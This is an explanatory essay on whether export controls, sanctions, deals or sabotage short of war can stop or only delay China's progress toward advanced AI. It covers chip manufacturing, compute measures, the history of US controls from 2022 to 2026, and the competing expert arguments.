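# Can China be stopped from reaching advanced AI without war?

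## What stopping China would mean, and how AI chips are made and controlled

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most capable AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models, and to the machines that make those chips. Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries that build advanced chipmaking machines, adopted similar rules soon afterwards. The policy rests on the idea that leading AI models need enormous amounts of computing power, which comes from a few kinds of chip, and that a few companies in the United States and allied countries control how those chips are made. People have disagreed ever since about whether such restrictions, or any other measures short of war, could stop China from reaching advanced AI or could only delay it. Some of the dispute is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people mean different things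 by "stop" and "advanced AI".

### Stop, slow, hold behind

Stopping China, in the strict sense, means making sure it never reaches a given level of AI. Slowing China means making it reach that level later. Holding China behind means keeping it a set distance behind the leader, however advanced the leader is.

A measure slows China if it makes China's progress slower than it would otherwise have been, and holds China behind if it keeps China behind the United States. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure, so every estimate of a delay is partly guesswork. Suppose a Chinese lab would have built some system in 2027, but export controls push the date to 2029. The controls have slowed China by two years, but if the leading American lab has setbacks and also builds the system in 2029, the gap between the countries is zero. China can also fall behind without being slowed,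 if the United States speeds up.

US export controls on chips achieved one aim but not another. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, the historian Chris Miller (2025) judged their effects separately on China's chipmaking, the quality of its AI models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. He thinks they held back its chipmaking. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was due to receive its first extreme ultraviolet machine (the kind that prints the finest circuits) in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller argues that with a supply of these machines, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. By comparison, China reportedly imported about a million Nvidia chips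 legally in 2024.

On models the verdict flips. Miller found no significant gap between Chinese and American models on the standard tests. So the same controls, over the same years, count as a success if the aim was to slow Chinese chipmaking and as a failure, at least up to mid-2025, if the aim was to hold Chinese models well behind. Neither half of that is beyond question. The first half leans on a guess about what SMIC would have done with machines it never got, and the second on test scores, which miss things. (Miller himself noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had to ration access to its R1 model after the release, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted it.)

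### Which advanced AI

The lowest bar is the level that leading models have already reached. A fixed bar gets easier to clear with time, because methods spread and the same result takes less computing power each year. When R1 came out in January 2025, it roughly matched the advanced models of OpenAI, Google and others, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Models at a level already reached can still be dangerous. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, because of what they could do in cyberattacks.

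Parity with the current leader is a harder standard to meet because the leader keeps improving. A Chinese lab can match everything American models did last year and still fall short. The United States holds China behind as long as it keeps China from reaching parity.

Then there are systems that could automate AI research by planning experiments, running them and learning from the results. The first country to build them might improve its AI faster than the other could copy it, so a lead of a few months would grow. Or progress might level off, and the follower would catch up as followers usually do. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that many decisions about chip controls depend on which of these outcomes one expects. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* used their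 point to support looser controls. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability.) A two-year delay could therefore matter a great deal just before AI research is automated, but very little at a level of AI that everyone will reach anyway.

### What counts as short of war

Measures short of war are trade, financial, diplomatic and covert measures that involve no open armed force. The main example is export controls, which are legal rules that forbid sending specified goods, software or services abroad or require a licence to do so. Other examples are limits on investment, pressure on allies, prosecutions of smugglers, negotiated agreements on AI, and covert sabotage such as a cyberattack on a chip factory. A naval blockade or a missile strike on a data centre counts as war.

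The line is a little arbitrary, since a government that catches a rival sabotaging its factories may decide it is already at war and respond accordingly. But the line separates what states do to each other fairly often from what they almost never do to a nuclear power.

### From a design to a data centre

American chip policy in 2026 centered on Nvidia's H200 processor, though newer Nvidia chips have overtaken it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes chips in general as smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. The H200's die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, is about as big as a postage stamp, which is huge by industry standards.

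An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia, in California, owns no chip factories; its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software and send the files to a manufacturer. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips made up 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, Google's 18 percent and Amazon's 11 percent, according to Stanford figures reproduced by the American Action Forum. Nvidia's main Chinese counterpart is Huawei, the telecoms company, whose Ascend processors had a small but growing share. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that Nvidia's H200 has better software than the Ascend, networks better in large clusters and does more work per watt. They add that the gap narrows when Chinese firms tune all the parts of a system to work together.

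TSMC, in Taiwan, does the manufacturing. Its chip factories, or fabs, build up circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. A wafer holds about sixty dies of the H200's size, and a single flaw in the wrong place can ruin a die, so output depends heavily on yield, the share of dies that work. Sixty dies give 48 good ones at a yield of 80 percent, but only 18 at 30 percent. Engineers name each generation of the process, or node, in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm). A smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits, though it no longer matches any actual length on the chip. TSMC's Chinese counterpart is SMIC, which is partly state-owned and makes Huawei's processors.

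Most of the politics is about lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern on the wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print in one exposure a pattern that a DUV machine has to split over several. Splitting the pattern, called multiple patterning, works, but each extra step takes time and can introduce flaws.

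Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and each costs over $100 million. Without them China should "in principle" be unable to make chips at the 2 nm and 3 nm nodes, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, though that may not hold in practice. ASML's Chinese counterpart, SMEE of Shanghai, has long made machines for older, coarser chips. Besides lithography machines, a fab needs machines that deposit material, etch it away, clean the wafer and inspect it. The big suppliers of these are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, the American Action Forum reports.

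A processor this fast sits idle unless data reach it quickly, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. SK Hynix of South Korea is the leading supplier, and its Chinese counterpart is CXMT. According to a figure quoted by CSIS, China's share of the world memory market rose from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years. But that figure covers all kinds of memory, and HBM is much harder to make. According to Miller, most of the HBM in Huawei's AI processors in mid-2025 was still bought or smuggled from abroad.

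Packaging puts the die and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC also does most of this work. People sometimes miscount chips by treating each die as a finished processor. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get about 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC before TSMC discovered the deception and stopped supplying them. Each Ascend 910C processor contains two dies, so 2 million dies make at most 1 million processors, and fewer if some fail.

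The finished H200s go into servers, typically eight to a server, and the servers go into a data centre with shared power, cooling and networking. AI companies routinely rent chips and use them remotely, so a Chinese company can train a model on processors abroad that it could not legally import. Tang and Tran note that the US House of Representatives has passed a bill to bring such remote access under export-control law.

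Governments can apply pressure at each of these steps, but their chances of success vary widely. CSIS notes that chipmaking machines are sold in small numbers, are heavy, and are hard to install and maintain without the maker's help. One EUV machine that ASML built for Intel weighs 165 tons. Chips are made by the million and are small enough to carry in a suitcase, and design software can be sent across a border undetected.

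### Compute, and how to count it

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models. The number of chips is a poor measure of it because chips differ so much. US export law uses a measure called total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The H20, a chip that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, does about 296 trillion and scores roughly 2,400.

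Analysts usually add up a mixed stock of chips by converting it into H100-equivalents. The H100, the H200's predecessor, does arithmetic at the same speed, so an H200 counts as one. An H20 counts as about 0.15. A company with 100,000 H200s and 100,000 H20s therefore has about 115,000 H100-equivalents. B300-equivalents use a newer and much faster Nvidia chip as the unit, so the same stock comes out as a smaller number.

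These units are rough because they measure arithmetic speed and ignore memory. The H20 is weak at arithmetic but moves data in and out of its memory faster than the H100. Memory is often the limit when running models, so the H20 is better at that task than its figure of 0.15 suggests. The units also don't show whether the chips are in use. Miller cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have stood unused in 2025, which he found puzzling. If those reports are right, the size of China's chip stock may be a poor measure of its strength.

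### The controls, and what officials said they were for

The US government had controlled chip exports to some degree for decades. The present campaign began in 2018, when it pressured the Netherlands over EUV machines, and in 2019 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology. The aim then was to keep China behind in technology generally, without a particular focus on AI.

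The stated US doctrine changed in September 2022. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, and that for advanced chips it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". Both are ways of holding China behind, but the newer one replaces a specified lead with one that has no upper limit.

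The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, announced the rules on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most capable AI chips, or anything meant for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to send equipment to a Chinese fab that made processors at 16 or 14 nm or below, working memory at 18 nm or below, or storage chips with 128 layers or more. Exporters supplying Chinese-owned fabs could expect a refusal. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains that practically every high-end chip in the world depends on American technology at some stage. Washington used that dependence to claim authority over foreign-made chips, so the rules also bind TSMC.

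Officials gave a military reason. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, spoke of keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. His colleague Thea Kendler mentioned China's wish to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its surveillance of its citizens. But the chip restrictions applied to every buyer in China, and outside analysts read their purpose more broadly. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, described them as an attempt to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. CSIS, drawing on its analyst Greg Allen, listed three goals: to cut off China's supply of the chips, to keep it from making its own, and to keep it from building chipmaking machines.

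The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower data exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced a new rule, dated 17 October 2023, that dropped the data-exchange test. The rule added a limit on performance density, meaning performance relative to the size of the die, so that buyers could not get round the speed limit by wiring many small chips together. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that the changes would make the controls more effective and shut off ways of evading them, and that the focus was still on military uses. In response, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

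The package of 2 December 2024 targeted China's own chip industry. It covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and, for the first time, HBM. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that exporters may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives the aims as slowing China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and impairing its development of its own chip industry. Matthew Axelrod, the head of export enforcement, spoke of stopping Chinese companies from using American technology to make advanced chips, but nobody in the announcement promised that China would never have advanced AI.

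The second Trump administration first tightened controls on chip sales to China. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) gives the official reason as the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later the administration reversed itself. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Quartz reported him saying that the United States wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build", so that Chinese developers would get addicted to American technology. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was concerned about Huawei's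 foreign sales. Fortune (2025) quotes him as not wanting the company to have "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

The 2024 package was based on the assumption that every advanced chip China got, or learned to make, was a gain for China. Lutnick instead assumed that selling China second-rate American chips would keep it from building first-rate ones. Both approaches aim to keep China behind, but his supports selling chips that the earlier one would withhold.

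In December 2025 President Trump extended Lutnick's theory to a more powerful chip, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gave the policy legal form. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such a licence. Now they would decide case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. Among other conditions, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that a seller send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States, that an independent American laboratory test the chips, and that the buyer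 screen anyone who uses them remotely.

Trump's reasons were jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, by then head of the bureau, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The rule's text comes closer to a strategic aim, since its conditions are partly meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. That would still keep China behind, but the gap could shrink to almost nothing without anyone breaking the rule. Sullivan, who had wanted the largest possible lead, called the decision "nuts".

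Tang and Tran cite estimates that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese fabs would make in 2026. They could not tell whether Washington meant to cap China's capability, slow its advance or just influence the conditions under which it develops. Few of those H200s have shipped, because Beijing capped purchases. Most of the October 2022 restrictions were still in place in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). By then, the Senate had added the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill. The act would bar most remaining sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China.

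## The case that China can be delayed but not stopped

Plenty of people who disagree about what Washington should do agree that it can't stop China. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, gave a short version of this view on a call with reporters in October 2026. Barring China from ASML's immersion machines, the better kind of DUV machine, "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" it, he said, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Dassen meant that China would still build its own chipmaking machines. Others say much the same about AI itself, and their reasons come down to five premises:

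1. Beijing will pay almost any price for advanced AI.
2. China can in time replace every foreign input with one made at home.
3. Controls leak while China does this.
4. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.
5. No pressure short of war makes a great power abandon a technology it thinks vital.

The conclusion is that measures short of war can delay China from reaching advanced AI but can't prevent it. Most people who hold this view argue from only two or three of the premises.

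### What the holders say for each premise

Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argues in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025) that advanced chips "simply reduce the cost of AI". A developer with worse chips can use more of them and more electricity, and China is expanding its electricity supply faster than the United States. On this account, a chip ban only makes AI more expensive for China. Kumar expects Beijing to pay the extra cost, above all for military systems, and to earn the money back later through scale. Beijing does seem ready to spend. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), by Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who has written several long critiques of the controls, describes a state venture fund of up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for chips, AI and similar fields, with a horizon of fifteen to twenty years. But the extra cost grows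 with the size of the system, so China can least easily afford it on the largest training runs, which are the ones that matter for parity with the leader.

Triolo also makes the fullest case that China can replace foreign inputs. He expects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without government support. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, wants roughly 70 percent self-sufficiency by the same year, which Triolo thinks China can reach in some areas but not all. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst quoted in Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, expects Chinese lithography machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. The 50 and 70 percent figures can mislead, because a fab that lacks just one of the 100 kinds of machine it needs may be unable to make the chip. Triolo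 himself writes that full freedom from American technology is "still quite distant".

Leaks matter because they supply China in the meantime. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports widespread smuggling, allegedly through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and a grey market that is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now concedes part of this, telling the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). According to Welingelichte Kringen's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans voorstel voor verdere exportbeperking*, Dassen said the MATCH Act would cut off eleven-year-old machine technology while considerable quantities of 3 and 4 nm chips already enter China. Some of that trade is legal, though. Triolo notes that the Chinese company Xiaomi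 still has TSMC make its 3 nm phone processors, which are not much use for training large models.

Chatham House emphasizes falling compute needs more than smuggling. It says developers increasingly improve models with better algorithms and designs, and by running finished models more efficiently, so a policy aimed at hardware misses much of the progress. Its main example is DeepSeek, which it credits with using memory carefully and training on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models.

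Suppose an American lab trains a system on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a Chinese lab has only 12,500. If better methods halve the compute needed every year, the Chinese lab can train the same system three years later without any new chips. If its chip stock also doubles every year, it needs only a year and a half. But the American lab can use the better methods too, and in the first case it still has eight times as many chips. Falling compute needs will eventually let China reach any fixed level of AI, but they won't by themselves let it catch up with the leader.

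The premise about pressure has the least argument behind it. Triolo comes closest to arguing for it in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. Some supporters of controls hope to isolate America's adversaries until they are better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else. Triolo predicts "a rude awakening". He argues that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to AI with human-level abilities across the board, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. His claim is that a threatened great power escalates when others expect it to yield. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about one government in a situation that no government has faced.

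### Which premises the conclusion needs

China can reach a given level of AI if it eventually makes everything it needs itself, or if the compute required for that level keeps falling. Either is enough, and in the second case China gets there with the chips it already has. Both routes assume that Beijing will keep funding the effort, but neither requires leaks in the export controls. Perfectly sealing the border would lengthen the delay, perhaps by a lot, but wouldn't stop China. Both sides of the debate devote a lot of attention to smuggling, which affects how long the delay lasts but has little bearing on whether China can be stopped.

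It is harder to argue that China will catch up with the United States, because China would have to rely almost entirely on replacing foreign technology with its own, and to do so faster than the frontier advances. By the time China has copied the chipmaking machines that ASML sells today, ASML will be selling better ones. It is consistent to believe both that China will certainly build 2026-level AI on its own chips and that it will stay several years behind the United States indefinitely.

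The argument also needs the premise about pressure, because the other premises concern only what China is able to do, and a country that can build something may still decide not to. Even with this premise, the argument doesn't show that nothing short of war would work. Sabotage could work without changing Beijing's mind if it destroyed equipment faster than China could rebuild it. And an agreement that limits both countries isn't pressure in the ordinary sense, since each side gets something. The five premises therefore support a narrower conclusion, that export controls and other one-sided pressure can't stop China. The broader conclusion also requires that sabotage would fail and that Beijing would never accept or keep a deal.

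The claim that China can't be stopped is compatible with a delay of six months or of twenty years, and people who make it rarely say which they mean. The difference is important because a delay that outlasts the period in which a lead matters is as useful as stopping China altogether. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that China is determined to build its own chip industry, but he thinks this will take "many years", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

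### Delay or backfire

The modest version of this view is that controls can delay China but do no more. Ma Jihua, another analyst in Global Times, says American restrictions limited the flow of some advanced equipment in the short term, but Chinese companies kept advancing. Several Western critics question even the delay. Chatham House says export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, although it accepts that they limit the compute Chinese companies have. Kumar says they have "barely slowed" China. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, asks what exactly the controls have slowed and finds that former officials have no clear answer.

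The stronger, backfire version of this argument is that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Chipmaking tools are the clearest example. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, a Chinese fab that had to compete with TSMC was reluctant to install inferior domestic machines while it could buy good foreign ones. Chinese toolmakers therefore had few demanding customers, so they earned little and had few chances to see how their machines failed in real production. When the controls cut off the foreign machines, the fabs had to buy domestic ones and help the toolmakers improve, which Triolo calls "rocket fuel".

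Huang says the same about processors. In remarks prepared for House members on 1 December 2026, he warned that restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market" (*‘I take full responsibility’*). In May he had described Huawei as "flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, compared China to someone stranded in a desert without food and asked how long such a person would take to plant a garden. Global Times covered the remark prominently in *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools*, and later claimed in a commentary that the controls had "accelerated" the building of an independent Chinese AI industry.

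The backfire version leaves out the short-term loss, which Fouquet's comparison also illustrates. A man in a desert plants his garden sooner than a man who lives beside a supermarket, but he is hungrier until it grows. Controls could speed up China's chip industry and slow its AI during the same years. They would help Chinese AI overall only if the extra domestic chips outweighed the lost foreign ones soon enough to matter. When a new American rule restricted China's remote use of advanced chips in November 2026, Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

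The backfire version is also hard to reconcile with the premise that Beijing will accept almost any sacrifice. If Beijing was always going to build its own chips regardless, controls could add little to its resolve. Triolo avoids this problem by arguing that China had not consistently pursued self-reliance in chips, and that the controls turned a half-hearted effort into a national priority. This is a factual claim about Chinese policy before and after 2022. If it is wrong, most of the backfire version is wrong too, but the modest version is unaffected.

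Many of the people making these arguments have something to gain from them. Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion. ASML made a third of its sales in China in 2025 and expects about 20 percent in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion. Triolo is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, which advises companies on doing business abroad, and Kumar has advised chip companies. Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which would like Washington to believe that controls are futile. (Amodei has an interest on the other side, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs.)

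A supplier's interest in selling doesn't make its claims false, and ASML probably knows more than anyone about how hard its machines are to copy. But the claim that a ban would backfire by speeding China up helps a supplier more than the claim that it would only slow China down, because a lawmaker may see a delay as a good reason to vote for the ban. The backfire claim therefore deserves closer scrutiny when it comes from a supplier. Chatham House, which is not a supplier, doesn't claim that controls speed China up.

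### Selling, racing and negotiating

Huang concludes that American companies should sell chips to China, within limits. To get there from the claim that China will succeed anyway, he needs Lutnick's premise that Chinese customers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them and buy fewer Chinese ones. Amodei shares Huang's belief in Beijing's determination but rejects this premise. In a post quoted in The Korea Times, he argues that if China will build its own industry regardless, sales only give it "a big boost" in the meantime. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, applies the same reasoning to chipmaking machines. He wants to stop ASML's sales to China because, he told a Dutch newspaper, Beijing will "inevitably" use the company's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market.

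Beijing's cap on H200 purchases counts against the premise that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American hardware. By rationing imports, Beijing can let in enough chips to help its AI companies while keeping most of the market for Huawei. American chips would then add to China's supply without displacing Chinese ones, which is close to the worst result for the United States.

Kumar makes another argument for selling, one that doesn't rely on dependence. He says that controls might still make sense if they did the United States no harm, but that they have lost it a huge market and provoked Chinese retaliation. He also assumes that these harms outweigh the value of the delay. That is easy to accept if the delay is close to zero, as he believes, but much harder if it falls just before someone automates AI research.

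Neither Huang nor Triolo would sell China everything. Huang wants the United States to get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Triolo would let the permitted performance rise as technology advances, while still protecting "the true frontier". Those limits make little sense unless withholding the best chips keeps China behind. Chatham House makes a similar claim about the weakness of chip controls, but it wants the United States and its allies to add thresholds on training compute, checks on who rents computing power in the cloud, and limits on who may use the models and at what scale. It also assumes that China would find several imperfect controls much harder to get round than one.

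Others infer that the United States must race and can't slow down. Triolo, who opposes this view, says it rests on the idea that the first country to reach AI with human-level abilities across the board wins, because it gains an advantage that the other can't undo. Without some such premise, it would be no disaster if China got there a year after the United States, or even a year before. The inference also assumes that the American lead is too short to allow any delay. If controls keep China two years behind, the United States could take an extra year over safety and still arrive first. So the modest version gives some reason to think that the United States can slow down. And if the winner could make the loser give up its AI without a war, the premise that no pressure short of war can stop China would be false.

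Triolo wants to involve China in setting international rules for AI safety, since rules that leave out one of the two leading AI powers can't bind it. But that China can't be stopped by pressure doesn't mean it would agree to stop or slow down. A negotiator has to assume that Beijing would accept limits Washington could also accept, and that each side could check whether the other was keeping them. The negotiator also needs something to trade, and if controls helped China, Beijing would have no reason to make concessions to remove them. Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* reports that China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" to the November rule, which suggests that Beijing would concede at least something.

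## The case that China can be held far enough behind to matter

Supporters of the controls mostly concede that China will get advanced AI eventually. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, describes predictable Chinese breakthroughs as "baked into the long arc of technological progress". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), one of the firmest defenders of the controls, accepted in a CFR interview that China has caught up in technologies where people thought it couldn't. Supporters still argue that the country with more compute will lead, that the American advantage in compute is growing, and that a lead of a year or two at the right time is worth the downsides of the controls.

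### How much time a lead in compute buys

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the American lead in AI rests entirely on compute. He thinks China is already level or ahead in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country whose supply only doubles each year falls further and further short. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, he expected Huawei's total output to fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent over the same period.

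If the ratio is what counts, selling China second-rate chips is a mistake, because they are second-rate only by American standards. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Split evenly among four Chinese internet companies, they would let each build a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest one then running. (The three million was his own supposition, roughly three times what the rule of January 2026 would allow.)

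David Feith of the Hudson Institute made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), he acknowledges that China has engineers, energy and capable companies but expects compute to decide the contest. He sees Chinese complaints about chip shortages and Chinese firms' efforts to smuggle chips as signs of a policy "that is biting". Smuggling does show that chips are scarce in China, but it also shows that some chips get past the controls, and each one eases the scarcity a little.

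These ratios still have to be converted into a lead in time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including the compute the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with compute in the past, that should put the American labs about 13 months ahead.

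Each step in ability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so the American lead depends on how many times the US compute advantage has doubled. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings and gives a lead of 13 months, so each doubling adds a little over three months. A 32-fold advantage would extend the lead to about 16 months, and a two-year lead would take an advantage of roughly 170-fold.

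This arithmetic is rough, but it makes the widening gap look less impressive, since even a dramatic change in the ratio moves the lead by only a few months. It also weakens McGuire's warning about the H200, because chip sales that doubled the Chinese labs' compute would shorten the American lead by about three months. The best reply from those who think China can be held back is that compute will soon matter more. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that labs with more compute run more experiments and so find better methods sooner, and that this effect will strengthen as AI does more of the research. If so, each doubling would add more months to the lead than it did in the past.

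Chinese labs are also closer to American ones than their compute would suggest. The Institute for Progress thinks they close about half of the 13-month gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. That leaves six or seven months, close to the seven-month average that the research group Epoch AI has measured. By these estimates, stopping distillation would widen the lead about as much as quadrupling the American compute advantage.

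### Whether the gap is widening

Not all defenders of controls think the trend favours the United States. Fedasiuk and Torres (*In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, 2026) agree that the ban on EUV machines has held, but they think Huawei is about to make advanced AI chips "by the millions" because Chinese fabs can still buy ASML's immersion DUV machines. They conclude that China is narrowing the gap in AI hardware.

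China's share of the world's compute can shrink even while its chip production rises quickly, provided that American production rises faster. In McGuire's generous scenario, Huawei makes four million chips in 2027, and its output still drops to 2 percent of Nvidia's that year. But the forecast assumes that SMIC stays stuck at 7 nm because it can't get better machines. That assumption is the forecast's weak point if Fedasiuk and Torres are right about what the older machines can do.

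Feith therefore thinks chipmaking equipment may matter more than any other export-control issue, since it would let China produce chips for years, whereas finished chips only add to the compute it has now. He supports the MATCH Act for that reason, along with bills on smuggling, remote access and distillation. He also blames the US government for enforcing its rules poorly. In mid-2026 it was on course to add fewer names to the Entity List than in any year of the past decade. It had also shelved a rule that would have covered companies at least half owned by a listed firm, after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Feith's claim that the United States can hold China behind thus depends on the government enforcing its controls better than it has so far.

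Harithas doubts that national chip totals are the right measure. He estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have about 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, but he thinks China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to keep up. When he wrote, the largest American training cluster had about 100,000 chips. He thought China could already match that and could possibly keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But he thought China's patchwork of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips would no longer be enough once a single leading model needed millions of chips, which he expected by 2030.

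That timing is a problem if the decisive years come sooner. Anthropic expects AI that transforms the economy and the military balance to arrive by 2028. If Harithas is right, China might still be able to train a leading model then, and the controls would have most of their effect after the period they were meant to influence. But a lab also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers, and a country that puts most of its chips into one training run has fewer left for either.

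### The answer to the backfire argument

Triolo's version of the backfire argument holds only if China's push for self-reliance was half-hearted before the controls. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, replies that Beijing had committed to self-reliance years earlier. It announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014, and the next year its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for domestic products to replace imports in key industries. Allen says China's strategy is to buy American AI chips for now and replace them as soon as possible. He thinks nobody could have talked China out of this, so Washington's only option was to make the strategy fail.

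Allen's evidence is less one-sided than he suggests. Researchers at Georgetown University went through 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. Allen uses this to show how much China's army depended on American chips. But it also means that five years after Made in China 2025 was launched, the army was still not buying Chinese ones. Perhaps none were good enough, or perhaps, as Triolo would say, Beijing wasn't yet trying very hard.

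Feith's better argument is that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones even though the United States never imposed comparable controls on any of them. Open trade didn't keep Chinese buyers loyal to foreign suppliers in those industries, and it is hard to see why it would in chips. He says loosening the chip controls would "subsidize" China's push for self-reliance. His examples are strong evidence against Lutnick's theory that Chinese developers would get addicted to American technology, though they don't show that controls have no effect on China's resolve.

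### What a year or two would be worth

There are two different reasons for wanting a lead. Harithas describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". On that theory, a small lead is enough if the country still holds it when AGI arrives. Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, so a lead is useful while it lasts but has to be renewed.

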